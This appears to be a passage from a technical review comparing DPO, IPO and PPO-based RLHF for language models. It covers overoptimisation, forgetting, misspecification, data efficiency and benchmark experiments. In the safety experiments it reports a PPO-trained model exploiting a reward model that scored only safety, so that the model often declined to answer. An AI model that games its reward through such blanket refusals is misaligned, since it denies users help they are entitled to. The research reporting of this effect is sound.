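Preferences can also form a cycle, for instance when different groups of labellers care about different things. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the reference policy stays uniform, and IPO is solved exactly in each round on data from the previous policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, from the fourth round onwards the policy puts more than 95% of its probability on a single response, which changes every round because each new policy learns to beat the one before. With $\beta = 0.5$, the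 policy converges to equal probabilities.

Chen and colleagues prove that training can fail in both ways, by oscillating or by collapsing onto a few responses, when updates are aggressive and most of the data come from the current policy. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and a parallel analysis shows similar behaviour in DPO. Strengthening the penalty or mixing in some older data can therefore make repeated training safer, but the model then changes more slowly.

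### Quality at the same distance from the reference policy

Comparing methods at the same KL divergence separates how much a policy has improved from how far it has moved from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* made this comparison for three offline losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC pushes each margin up only until it reaches a fixed value. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with seven values of $\beta$ for each.

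With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell, as described earlier. When $\beta$ was small, the largest model usually performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. More training moved it further from the reference policy and made its summaries worse. The smallest model moved furthest and began to deteriorate almost immediately. At the same $\beta$, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

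Similarly, as the average log-probability of preferred responses fell, win rates first improved and later declined. Some of this displacement therefore accompanied useful learning.

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the online runs also got worse eventually, but they reached a higher peak first. The smaller preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, which helps to explain the decline.

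Neither experiment included PPO. In the earlier study with a gold-standard reward model, quality rose and then fell under reinforcement learning, but that study used different models and measured quality differently, so its curve can't be compared directly with DPO's. The case for PPO at equal KL divergence therefore rests largely on its similarity to online IPO, since both use fresh samples and a separate preference or reward model.

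### Forgetting other skills

A policy that moves less may also retain more of its earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on maths, science questions, tool use and a robotics task. The GRPO runs used a reward based only on whether the answer was correct, with no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models scored considerably worse.

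Their explanation is that most tasks have many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the original model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and is otherwise wrong. Reinforcement learning mostly samples and reinforces the first. Even if the trained model gives only that answer, its KL divergence from the original model is 1.20. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses the second answer leads to the same accuracy but a divergence of 2.30.

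Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting regardless of the training method. They averaged over the original model's outputs, whereas the KL penalty averages over the trained policy's. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language-model experiments. In the image task, they constructed the training labels that required the smallest possible divergence from the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended more on the solution reached than on the algorithm used.

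The main comparison did not include DPO, which differs from supervised training in using a reference policy and rejected responses. A further test varied the use of both fresh samples and negative examples. Methods that used fresh samples forgot less, with or without negative examples. This suggests that offline DPO would forget more than online DPO, though a large $\beta$ or data from the reference policy could reduce the difference.

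Training on fresh samples can still make a model worse at tasks its training prompts don't cover. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. After the same kind of chat training, a model that had reached 58.7% through maths training fell to 33.3%. Training on both sets of prompts together gave 57.3% on Math500 and a slightly higher AlpacaEval 2 score than chat training alone (65.6% against 62.8%).

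## When the model cannot represent the optimum, and which method learns from less data

The shared optimum specifies an exact probability for every response to every prompt. A network with limited parameters may be unable to match all of these probabilities, and a reward model may be unable to match every true reward. Either limitation is called *misspecification*, and it remains however much data the model is trained on.

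When the model cannot represent the optimal policy, the two methods fall short of it in different ways. Among the policies the model can represent, PPO-based RLHF searches for the one that scores highest on the KL-regularised objective, while DPO searches for the one whose margins best match the labels. The best policy by one of these criteria can be a poor one by the other.

### Four combinations of strong and weak models

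*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation, so that only the limits of the models matter. It evaluates each trained policy by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

A small example based on theirs covers all four combinations. It has three responses with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$. A restricted reward model must score the third response as the average of the other two. The same constraint applies to the scores that a restricted policy passes to the softmax.

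| Reward model | Policy | Objective reached by RLHF | Objective reached by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With no restrictions, both methods reach the shared optimum, which splits almost all the probability evenly between the two good responses.

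A restricted policy can't put the third response below both good ones, because putting it below one means putting it above the other. RLHF gives nearly all the probability to one of the good responses and very little to the other. DPO stays at the reference policy, because labellers prefer each good response to the third equally often, so any change that fits the comparisons with one good response better fits the comparisons with the other worse.

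The RLHF figure depends on exact optimisation. By symmetry, the gradient of the RLHF objective is also zero at the reference policy, so PPO would need sampling noise to move away from that policy.

When only the reward model is restricted, the same conflict makes it give all three responses the same score. Moving away from the reference policy then cannot improve PPO's objective, while DPO fits the labels directly and reaches the optimum. This case is plausible when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

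The second and third rows reflect general results. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the reward model is adequate, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the policy is adequate.

Sampling new responses during training does not necessarily fix DPO when the policy cannot represent the optimum. Shi and colleagues prove this with a version of the example in which the good responses have a reward of 12, $\beta = 1$ and the policy can move only a limited distance. Online DPO stays at the uniform policy even with the PILAF sampler, which was designed to bring DPO's updates closer to the RLHF gradient. The uniform policy scores 8.0 on the objective, while the best available policy scores 9.9.

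### When both models have the same limits

The methods tie in the last row because the two classes match, meaning that the reward model can represent exactly the functions that are implicit rewards of available policies, apart from a constant for each prompt. Both methods then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they learn the same reward. Since every policy is the best one for its own implicit reward, the second stage of RLHF returns the policy that DPO found. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves equivalences of this kind for any number of comparisons and any coverage. The methods agree even when neither model can represent the optimum, as long as both models have the same limits.

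Online DPO can do better than both here. Suppose the three responses have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, with $\beta = 1$ and the same limited policy as before. The policy can rank the first response above the third only by ranking the second below the third, which contradicts the labels comparing those two. Offline DPO compromises by giving the best response a probability of 0.59. In online DPO, the second response becomes rare during training, so it appears in fewer comparisons and has less influence, and the best response ends up with a probability of 0.87.

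If both models are inadequate in different ways, either method can perform better. A richer reward model does not guarantee that RLHF will do better, but the example Shi and colleagues use to prove this involves a loss of only about 0.000005 on the objective. Their propositions show which outcomes are possible, but not how large the differences are in practice.

### When the mix of comparisons decides the result

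In the symmetric example, DPO is useless but not harmful when the policy is restricted. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can make a restricted policy worse than the reference policy, even with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and exact optimisation.

Their example has a middling response with reward 2, a best response with reward 3 and a worst response with reward 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so it is uniform. A positive $\theta$ makes the middling response more probable than the worst one, but it also makes the best response less probable than the worst.

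The table shows the outcomes with $\beta = 1$.

| Policy | Middling | Best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between middling and worst | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.87 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the third row, the remaining comparisons are split equally between the other two pairs. Every label still matches the true reward, but most comparisons are between the middling response and the worst one. DPO fits these by raising $\theta$, which halves the probability of the best response.

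Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection. The true reward lies outside the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, and DPO picks the nearest member of that set. The frequency of each comparison determines how distance is measured, so changing the mix of pairs can change which member is nearest. If the true reward were inside the set, its distance would be zero, and DPO would pick it under any mix that links all the responses. The reward model in this example can express the true reward, so RLHF gives the same result under any such mix.

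Here the margin between the best and middling responses moves in the wrong direction, whereas in likelihood displacement the margin improves while the preferred response loses probability. Better coverage would not help. The reference policy is uniform, so no policy can make a response more than three times as probable as the reference does, and the strict global coverage condition already holds with a constant of 3.

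### A repair that adds extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset its own adjustable number $\delta$. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express.

Without any restriction, the extra numbers could explain all the labels and leave the policy nothing to learn. They must therefore satisfy

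$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0$$

Adding such a $\delta$ to the reward has no first-order effect on the policy that RLHF would choose near the reference policy. In the example, the condition requires the middling and best responses to have the same $\delta$. Minimising the loss then fits every comparison exactly and gives $\theta = -1/(2\beta)$, whichever pairs are most common.

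With $\beta = 1$, that policy has an average reward of 2.20, higher than DPO achieved with either mix but lower than RLHF's 2.42. The remaining gap comes from a linear approximation that is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near the reference. DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1 may be far too small for the approximation to hold.

In practice, AuxDPO has two extra variables for each pair and adds a penalty for violating the condition on the dataset. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent. If so, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Any benefit must then come from enforcing the condition loosely, which the theory does not cover.

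AuxDPO nevertheless did well in experiments. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39.3% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of specialist subjects, compared with 32.6% with DPOP, 31.7% with IPO, 27.1% with DPO and 25.4% before preference training. AuxDPO was also usually the best at ranking preferred responses above rejected ones, although IPO beat it on MMLU-Pro pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. None of these comparisons included RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO recovers the RLHF policy.

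### Why the policy has more to learn

A reward model and a policy often start from the same network, but Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder target. It has to choose each token before it knows how the response will end, while a reward model only has to score a finished response.

Written token by token, the shared optimum is

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\big(q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\beta\big)$$

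At the last token, $q^*$ is the reward for the whole response. At every earlier token, it is a *soft value*, an average over possible next tokens in which the better continuations count for more:

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 2, an incorrect one earns 0, and $\beta = 1$. The reference policy starts with each of two opening words half the time. It reaches a correct answer 50% of the time after the first word and 1% of the time after the second. The soft values of the two words are 1.43 and 0.06, so the optimal policy chooses the first word about four times as often as the second.

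The reward model can ignore the openings because it can check the answer, but the policy has to learn how each opening affects the rest of the response. The policy's target also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy succeeded equally often after both openings, the openings would have equal soft values under the same reward.

A policy trained with PPO also has to learn these soft values, but it can learn them from as many scored samples as the developer has the compute to generate, and those samples need no human labels. DPO has to infer the soft values from the preference dataset.

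### Learning a reward that depends on few features

Shi and colleagues turn this argument into a result about sample size. In their construction, a response has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and $d$ numerical features describe each token in context. Apart from a factor of $\beta$, the true reward is

$$r(a,b) = w^\top\psi(a) + \psi_1(a,b)$$

Here $\psi(a)$ is the feature vector of the first token and $\psi_1(a,b)$ is the first feature of the second token. The weight vector $w$ is *sparse*, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero.

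The second token's first feature also depends on the first token, through a vector $u$ that can have $d$ non-zero entries:

$$\psi_1(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + u^\top\psi(a)$$

When the policy chooses the first token, it has to allow for this effect on the second. Its weights for the first token must therefore be $w + u$, which is not sparse, while the reward model needs only the sparse vector $w$.

The theorem fixes the second token's weights at their correct values and compares the average squared error in reward differences after $n$ comparisons.

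| Method of estimation | Error, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| Reward model limited to $k$ non-zero weights | At most $k\log d/n$ |
| Reward model with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights | At most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |
| DPO | At least $d/n$, once $n$ is large enough |

With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, the first rate is about 14 times better than DPO's. The advantage shrinks quickly as more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that effective reward models used between 4.2% and 7.5% of the available features. If 5% of the 1,000 features matter, the first rate is only about three times better.

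The best rate also comes from an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which is impractical when there are many. The penalised version is practical, but its guarantee does not establish an advantage over DPO. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is larger than roughly $d^2$, which is a million comparisons for 1,000 features. At that point, with 50 relevant features, the penalised estimator's guarantee is about 0.019, compared with 0.001 for $d/n$. The penalised estimator may do better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

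The lower bound also treats the policy's whole weight vector as unknown, which is fair for ordinary DPO but not for every possible direct method. Since $u$ comes from the features and the reference policy, a learner could in principle compute it without labels and then search for a sparse $w$.

The result depends on modelling responses token by token. If each whole response has a single feature vector, and both the reward and the policy's log-ratios are linear in it, the two methods have the same target and need the same amount of data. The proof covers only two-token responses, though the argument about soft values applies to longer ones.

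### The effect of model size, sample size and beta

An earlier analysis by Nika and colleagues treats each response as a whole. The reward is linear in $d_R$ features and the policy's scores are linear in $d_P$ features, both of which can represent the answer. Apart from coverage constants and a cost of regularisation that affects both methods, their bounds on lost reward are of the order of

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

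If the reward and the policy each have 100 features and $\beta = 0.1$, the two bounds are equal at 10,000 comparisons. RLHF has the better bound with fewer comparisons, and DPO with more. If the policy has 1,000 features, the crossover moves to a million comparisons. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF has the advantage when data are scarce or the reward is simpler than the policy. Choosing $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ gives DPO a bound of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so the two bounds then differ only because the reward and the policy may have different numbers of features.

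DPO's apparent advantage with plentiful data is doubtful. If the reward and policy use the same features, the reward and policy classes match (leaving aside limits on the size of the parameters), so both methods return the same policy at every sample size. On the regularised objective, RLHF falls short of the shared optimum by $\beta$ times the KL divergence between its policy and the optimal one. For a fixed $\beta$, this gap falls with the square of the reward error, so the square-root rate probably understates how fast RLHF improves with large datasets.

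Their result for an inadequate reward model is more persuasive. If the best-fitting reward model is off by up to $\epsilon$ on some responses, RLHF's bound gains a term of $2\epsilon$ that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra term is at most that large, and reducing $\beta$ as the dataset grows can shrink it. This agrees with the case where a weak reward model makes DPO the better choice.

### Small-scale tests with GPT-2

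Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as a stand-in for the true reward and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

The experiment compared RLHF with online DPO. The strong reward model was the true reward. For the weak one, only the last block of the network and a new output layer were trained. All layers of the strong policy were trained, while the first half of the weak policy was frozen.

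RLHF did better with a strong reward model and a weak policy, and DPO did better with a weak reward model and a strong policy. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which the paper attributes to an especially weak reward model. When both were strong, RLHF gained a clear advantage as the experimenters scaled up the rewards. This result also fits the theory, because online DPO's approximation to the RLHF gradient gets worse as reward differences grow.

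Another experiment compared how well DPO and a reward model learn the reward from 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. Both started from the same supervised model and reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. The reward model outperformed DPO as the data became scarcer, both when the labels marked which response was better overall and when they marked which was safer. The reward model had no sparsity constraint, so the result supports the general claim about data efficiency but doesn't test the theorem's explanation.

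The direction of these results is encouraging for the theory, but their small scale is a serious limitation, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Current language models are far larger than GPT-2-large, and freezing half the layers is a much cruder constraint than a large, fully trained policy would face. The experiments show that model capacity can reverse the ranking of the methods, but not how often it does so in normal use.

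### Is judging simpler than generating?

Swamy and colleagues ask why online methods did better than offline ones in several experiments, even though a reward model can only lose information about the labels it learned from. Their equivalence theorems imply that training a reward model first should gain nothing when the reward and policy classes match.

Their theory includes an example of sampling that adds nothing. SPIN treats human-written responses as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. With a linear loss, its average update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. The samples contribute the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, which is always zero because the probabilities sum to one.

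They then looked for the missing advantage by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both the online and offline versions used the DPO loss, so a difference between PPO and DPO as optimisers could not explain the results. They trained the reward models on the same data as offline DPO, starting from the same supervised checkpoint with one added linear layer.

Swamy and colleagues report evidence against three explanations:

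- Online training does a better job of keeping the policy close to the reference policy.
- Sampling from the current policy makes optimisation easier.
- A reward model can learn from a wider range of data than a policy can.

They accept that these factors may still contribute, but argue that none is a full explanation. They also doubt the standard argument that online learners benefit from practising recovering from mistakes, since a language model normally cannot delete a token it has produced.

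They favour an explanation based on a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that on many problems, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, but the puzzle may be hard to solve. If the same holds for preferences, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for simple rules, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

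A toy case shows how much this could help. If each response consists of ten binary tokens, there are 1,024 responses and $2^{1024}$ ways to divide them into good and bad. Only 20 rules depend on the value of a single token, such as "the third token is 1". If the true rule is one of these, a few labels will usually identify it. A learner that allows every division would learn nothing from those labels about the responses it had not seen.

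This is close to the sparse-reward construction, where the reward model also gains by searching only for simple answers. Shi and colleagues support their theory with two further findings by Swamy and colleagues. One suggests that policies need to be larger than reward models to avoid misspecification. The other, with Pythia-1.4B, suggests that online DPO adds little when the policy is too weak.

The equivalence theorem raises an objection to this hypothesis. If the two classes match and both methods reach the exact optimum, they return the same policy however simple the true reward is. Swamy and colleagues say that the simple reward is easier to learn even over the same class of functions. This can produce a better policy only if something other than the loss, such as the starting point, the optimiser or early stopping, makes training favour simple reward models. In the sparse construction,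 that preference is built into the estimator.

It is also hard to tell in advance which preferences are simple to judge. A program can check a sum, but judging whether an essay is insightful may require much of the skill needed to write one. The hypothesis predicts a smaller advantage for a separate reward model in such cases. Finally, ruling out other explanations supports the hypothesis only indirectly, especially if several causes act together. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against it.

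### DPO's implicit reward as a judge

If the policy's target is harder to learn, the implicit reward should be worse than a trained reward model at judging new responses. The GPT-2 experiment is consistent with this. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Razin and co-workers with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO learned the reward less well than RLHF did.

The soft values are one possible explanation, because DPO has to learn both what people prefer and how the reference policy tends to continue each partial response. The two models also compute their scores differently, which may matter. A reward model processes the whole response and converts its final hidden state into a number, while DPO's implicit reward is a sum of changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens. A paraphrase has different terms in that sum, and training on the original wording may hardly have changed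 them.

Experiments by Tang and colleagues showed that a model can be worse at ranking responses without being worse at generating them. Poor ranking matters more directly when a developer uses the implicit reward to rank new samples or label further training data. A separate reward model is probably safer for these tasks, unless it is much smaller than the policy.

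## Head-to-head experiments and how the trained models behave

A trained model can score higher because of its algorithm, but also because it had better data, a longer hyperparameter search or a judge that resembles its reward model. A fair test of DPO against PPO starts both from the same model, trains them on the same preference data and spends similar effort on tuning each. The researchers should state which reward model PPO used, because its errors limit what PPO can achieve, and should use a judge that had no part in training. They should also compare policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, or plot quality against divergence over a range of settings.

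Apart from Rafailov and colleagues' original comparison and the study by Xu and colleagues, two experiments matter most here. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on five preference datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO with three direct methods on several kinds of behaviour. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) covers eight direct methods, including IPO, all tuned under one protocol, but does not include PPO.

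| Experiment | Same start and data | Tuning | Reward for PPO | KL divergence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, sentiment | Yes | Several penalty strengths for each | True or learned | Full curve | The classifier that labelled the training pairs |
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | Yes | Little for DPO | Learned | Not matched | GPT-4 and people |
| Xu and colleagues, chat | In some comparisons | More for PPO | Learned | Not matched | Separate reward models, GPT-4 and people |
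| Xu and colleagues, code | Same start, different data | More for PPO | Test results | Not matched | Hidden tests |
| Ivison and colleagues | Yes | Pilot searches for both | Learned from the same comparisons | Not matched | Mostly fixed answers, some GPT-4 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Yes | PPO's KL penalty only | Learned from the same comparisons | Kept below 6 for PPO only | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Yes | Similar searches for all | No PPO run | Full curves | GPT models |

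None of the experiments with PPO meets every condition.

### Early results in favour of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues first compared the methods on a task with a known reward. GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. They plotted average reward against KL divergence for 22 runs with different methods and settings. DPO had a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's score instead of a learned reward.

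That last result points to an optimisation problem in PPO rather than a better objective in DPO. At any given KL divergence, no policy can have a higher average reward than the shared optimum for the true reward with the matching $\beta$. PPO was trained to maximise this true reward with a KL penalty, so if DPO did better at the same KL divergence, PPO had not reached the optimum.

On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. PPO's win rate fell more as the temperature rose. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Song and colleagues later found the opposite order on the same Reddit task using Pythia models, where PPO had a higher win rate than HyPO, and HyPO a higher one than DPO.

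### Safety and helpfulness

Xu and colleagues argued that PPO had done poorly on academic benchmarks because it was poorly tuned. One of their tests used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one as preferred otherwise. The initial model was Llama-2-7B after supervised training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Some runs added supervised training on safe responses from SafeRLHF, which brings the reference policy closer to the responses in the comparison data.

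Two models not used in training scored the results. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

| Method | Supervised training before it | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO | Alpaca | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | Alpaca and safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | Alpaca and safe responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
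| PPO | Alpaca and safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

The paper's main results table compares the PPO run in the third row with iterative DPO, although the two started from different models. When both start from the same model, PPO's lead in helpfulness grows from 4.7 to 7.4.

The extra supervised training raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points and hardly changed PPO's. Iterative DPO, which trains on fresh samples, improved safety even more, reaching 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. But it never became as helpful as PPO, which was the main difference between the two models and one that the safety rate does not measure.

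However, PPO was not always more helpful. Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, then those in which both were safe. Each remaining pair had one safe and one unsafe response, so the data contained almost no information about which of two safe answers was more useful.

| Data | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
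| All pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Without pairs of unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 | 92.6% | +5.88 |
| Also without pairs of safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

On the last dataset, PPO produced a model that often declined to answer, because the reward model was trained to score only safety and a refusal is always safe. The DPO and PPO columns are not strictly comparable, since the DPO runs had the extra supervised training and the PPO runs apparently did not. Still, the drop of almost 14 points within the PPO column is large and shows how thoroughly PPO can exploit an incomplete reward model.

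The gap was smaller in general dialogue. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, a separate reward model scored the supervised model at 0.532, DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Human judges also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

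The same experiment casts doubt on the common explanation that PPO leads DPO because it applies a KL penalty to fresh samples. PPO scored 0.718 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.705 with no KL penalty, so the penalty can't have contributed much to its lead of 0.107 over DPO. But raising $\beta$ to 0.2 removed most of that lead, with PPO falling to 0.629 while DPO scored 0.597.

### Code and the cost of tuning PPO

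Programming problems allow a more exact reward. On APPS, a set of problems at three levels of difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave PPO a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. This removes reward model error from the comparison, but it also removes human preferences, so the result applies more to reinforcement learning than to RLHF.

For iterative DPO, the researchers sampled five programs per problem from the initial model and labelled them with the same tests. If all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset became the preferred response. The table shows the share of introductory problems that each Code Llama model solved within five attempts.

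| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning at 34 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. The relative gain at 34 billion was larger on competition problems, where the share solved rose from 3.9% to 9.1%. Iterative DPO never improved on the supervised model.

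PPO's success depended heavily on its implementation. Xu and colleagues started with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. They normalised the advantages within each batch, increased the batch size, and slowly moved the reference policy towards the policy being trained. The table shows the results for the 34-billion-parameter model on APPS and the harder programming problems in CodeContests, and for Llama-2-7B on dialogue.

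| Training | APPS, introductory | CodeContests, within 1,000 attempts | HH-RLHF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 12.0% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 7.7% | 0.706 |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 15.4% | 0.716 |
| And a large batch | 42.3% | 19.6% | 0.716 |
| And a moving reference policy | 44.4% | 21.4% | 0.718 |

Baseline PPO scored 18.0% on the introductory APPS problems, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO, so testing only the baseline would have reversed the ranking. On dialogue, even baseline PPO was well ahead of DPO, so careful tuning can't be the whole reason for PPO's lead on that dataset.

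The moving reference policy changes PPO's objective, whereas the other two changes help PPO optimise it. As with repeated rounds of training, the penalty weakens when the reference policy follows the trained one. The best version of PPO therefore had a different optimum from the one it is supposed to share with DPO.

Xu and colleagues searched hyperparameters less extensively for DPO than for PPO. They kept DPO's learning rate fixed, varied the batch size and tested a few values of $\beta$, which made little difference. On code, they trained PPO for up to 16 epochs but DPO for only one, because DPO's results had already deteriorated by then.

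DPO's worst failure was on CodeContests. Each model generated 1,000 programs per problem, and up to ten of those that passed the public tests were then run on hidden tests. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and produced many meaningless snippets of code.

### Separating the algorithm from the data

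To test how much the choice of algorithm matters relative to other factors, Ivison and colleagues varied the data, algorithm, reward model and prompts separately. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model based on Llama 2, and evaluated the trained models on 11 benchmarks. They searched for good hyperparameters for both algorithms in pilot runs. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons as DPO and used the prompts from those comparisons for PPO.

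| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding, PPO minus DPO | Truthfulness, PPO minus DPO | Safety, PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

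PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, but by a mean of only 0.7 points. Changing the dataset moved DPO's average by up to 6.3 points. A developer with poor preference data would probably gain more from replacing it than from switching to PPO.

Some of the category averages also need careful interpretation. The paper reports that PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, but nearly all of that gain came from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe than it was before preference training. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average. PPO's advantage in coding is more consistent and appeared on all five datasets.

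The quality of the responses mattered surprisingly little. When Ivison and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback with responses only from strong, middling or weak models, the DPO averages were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. They conclude that the preference labels matter more than the models that generated the responses. Pan and colleagues found a much larger effect, but they varied the quality of the preferred response relative to other responses to the same prompt, whereas both responses in each of Ivison's pairs came from models of similar strength.

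For PPO on UltraFeedback, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

A more accurate reward model did not guarantee a better policy. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons, over four times as many as before. It scored 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank pairs correctly, up from 61.0. But the policy trained against it had a slightly lower average score, 61.6.

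Prompts helped when they closely matched the test. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. Adding more maths and coding prompts to a general mixture did not raise the overall average, and in one case lowered it sharply. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 64.1 with DPO and 65.8 with PPO and the large reward model. With the mixed prompts, its PPO average fell to 58.9 and its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

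These runs support PPO if the developer wants the best result and has the resources to tune it. They don't show which method gives the better result for the same amount of computation, because PPO used far more in Ivison and colleagues' experiments.

### Refusals, length and variety

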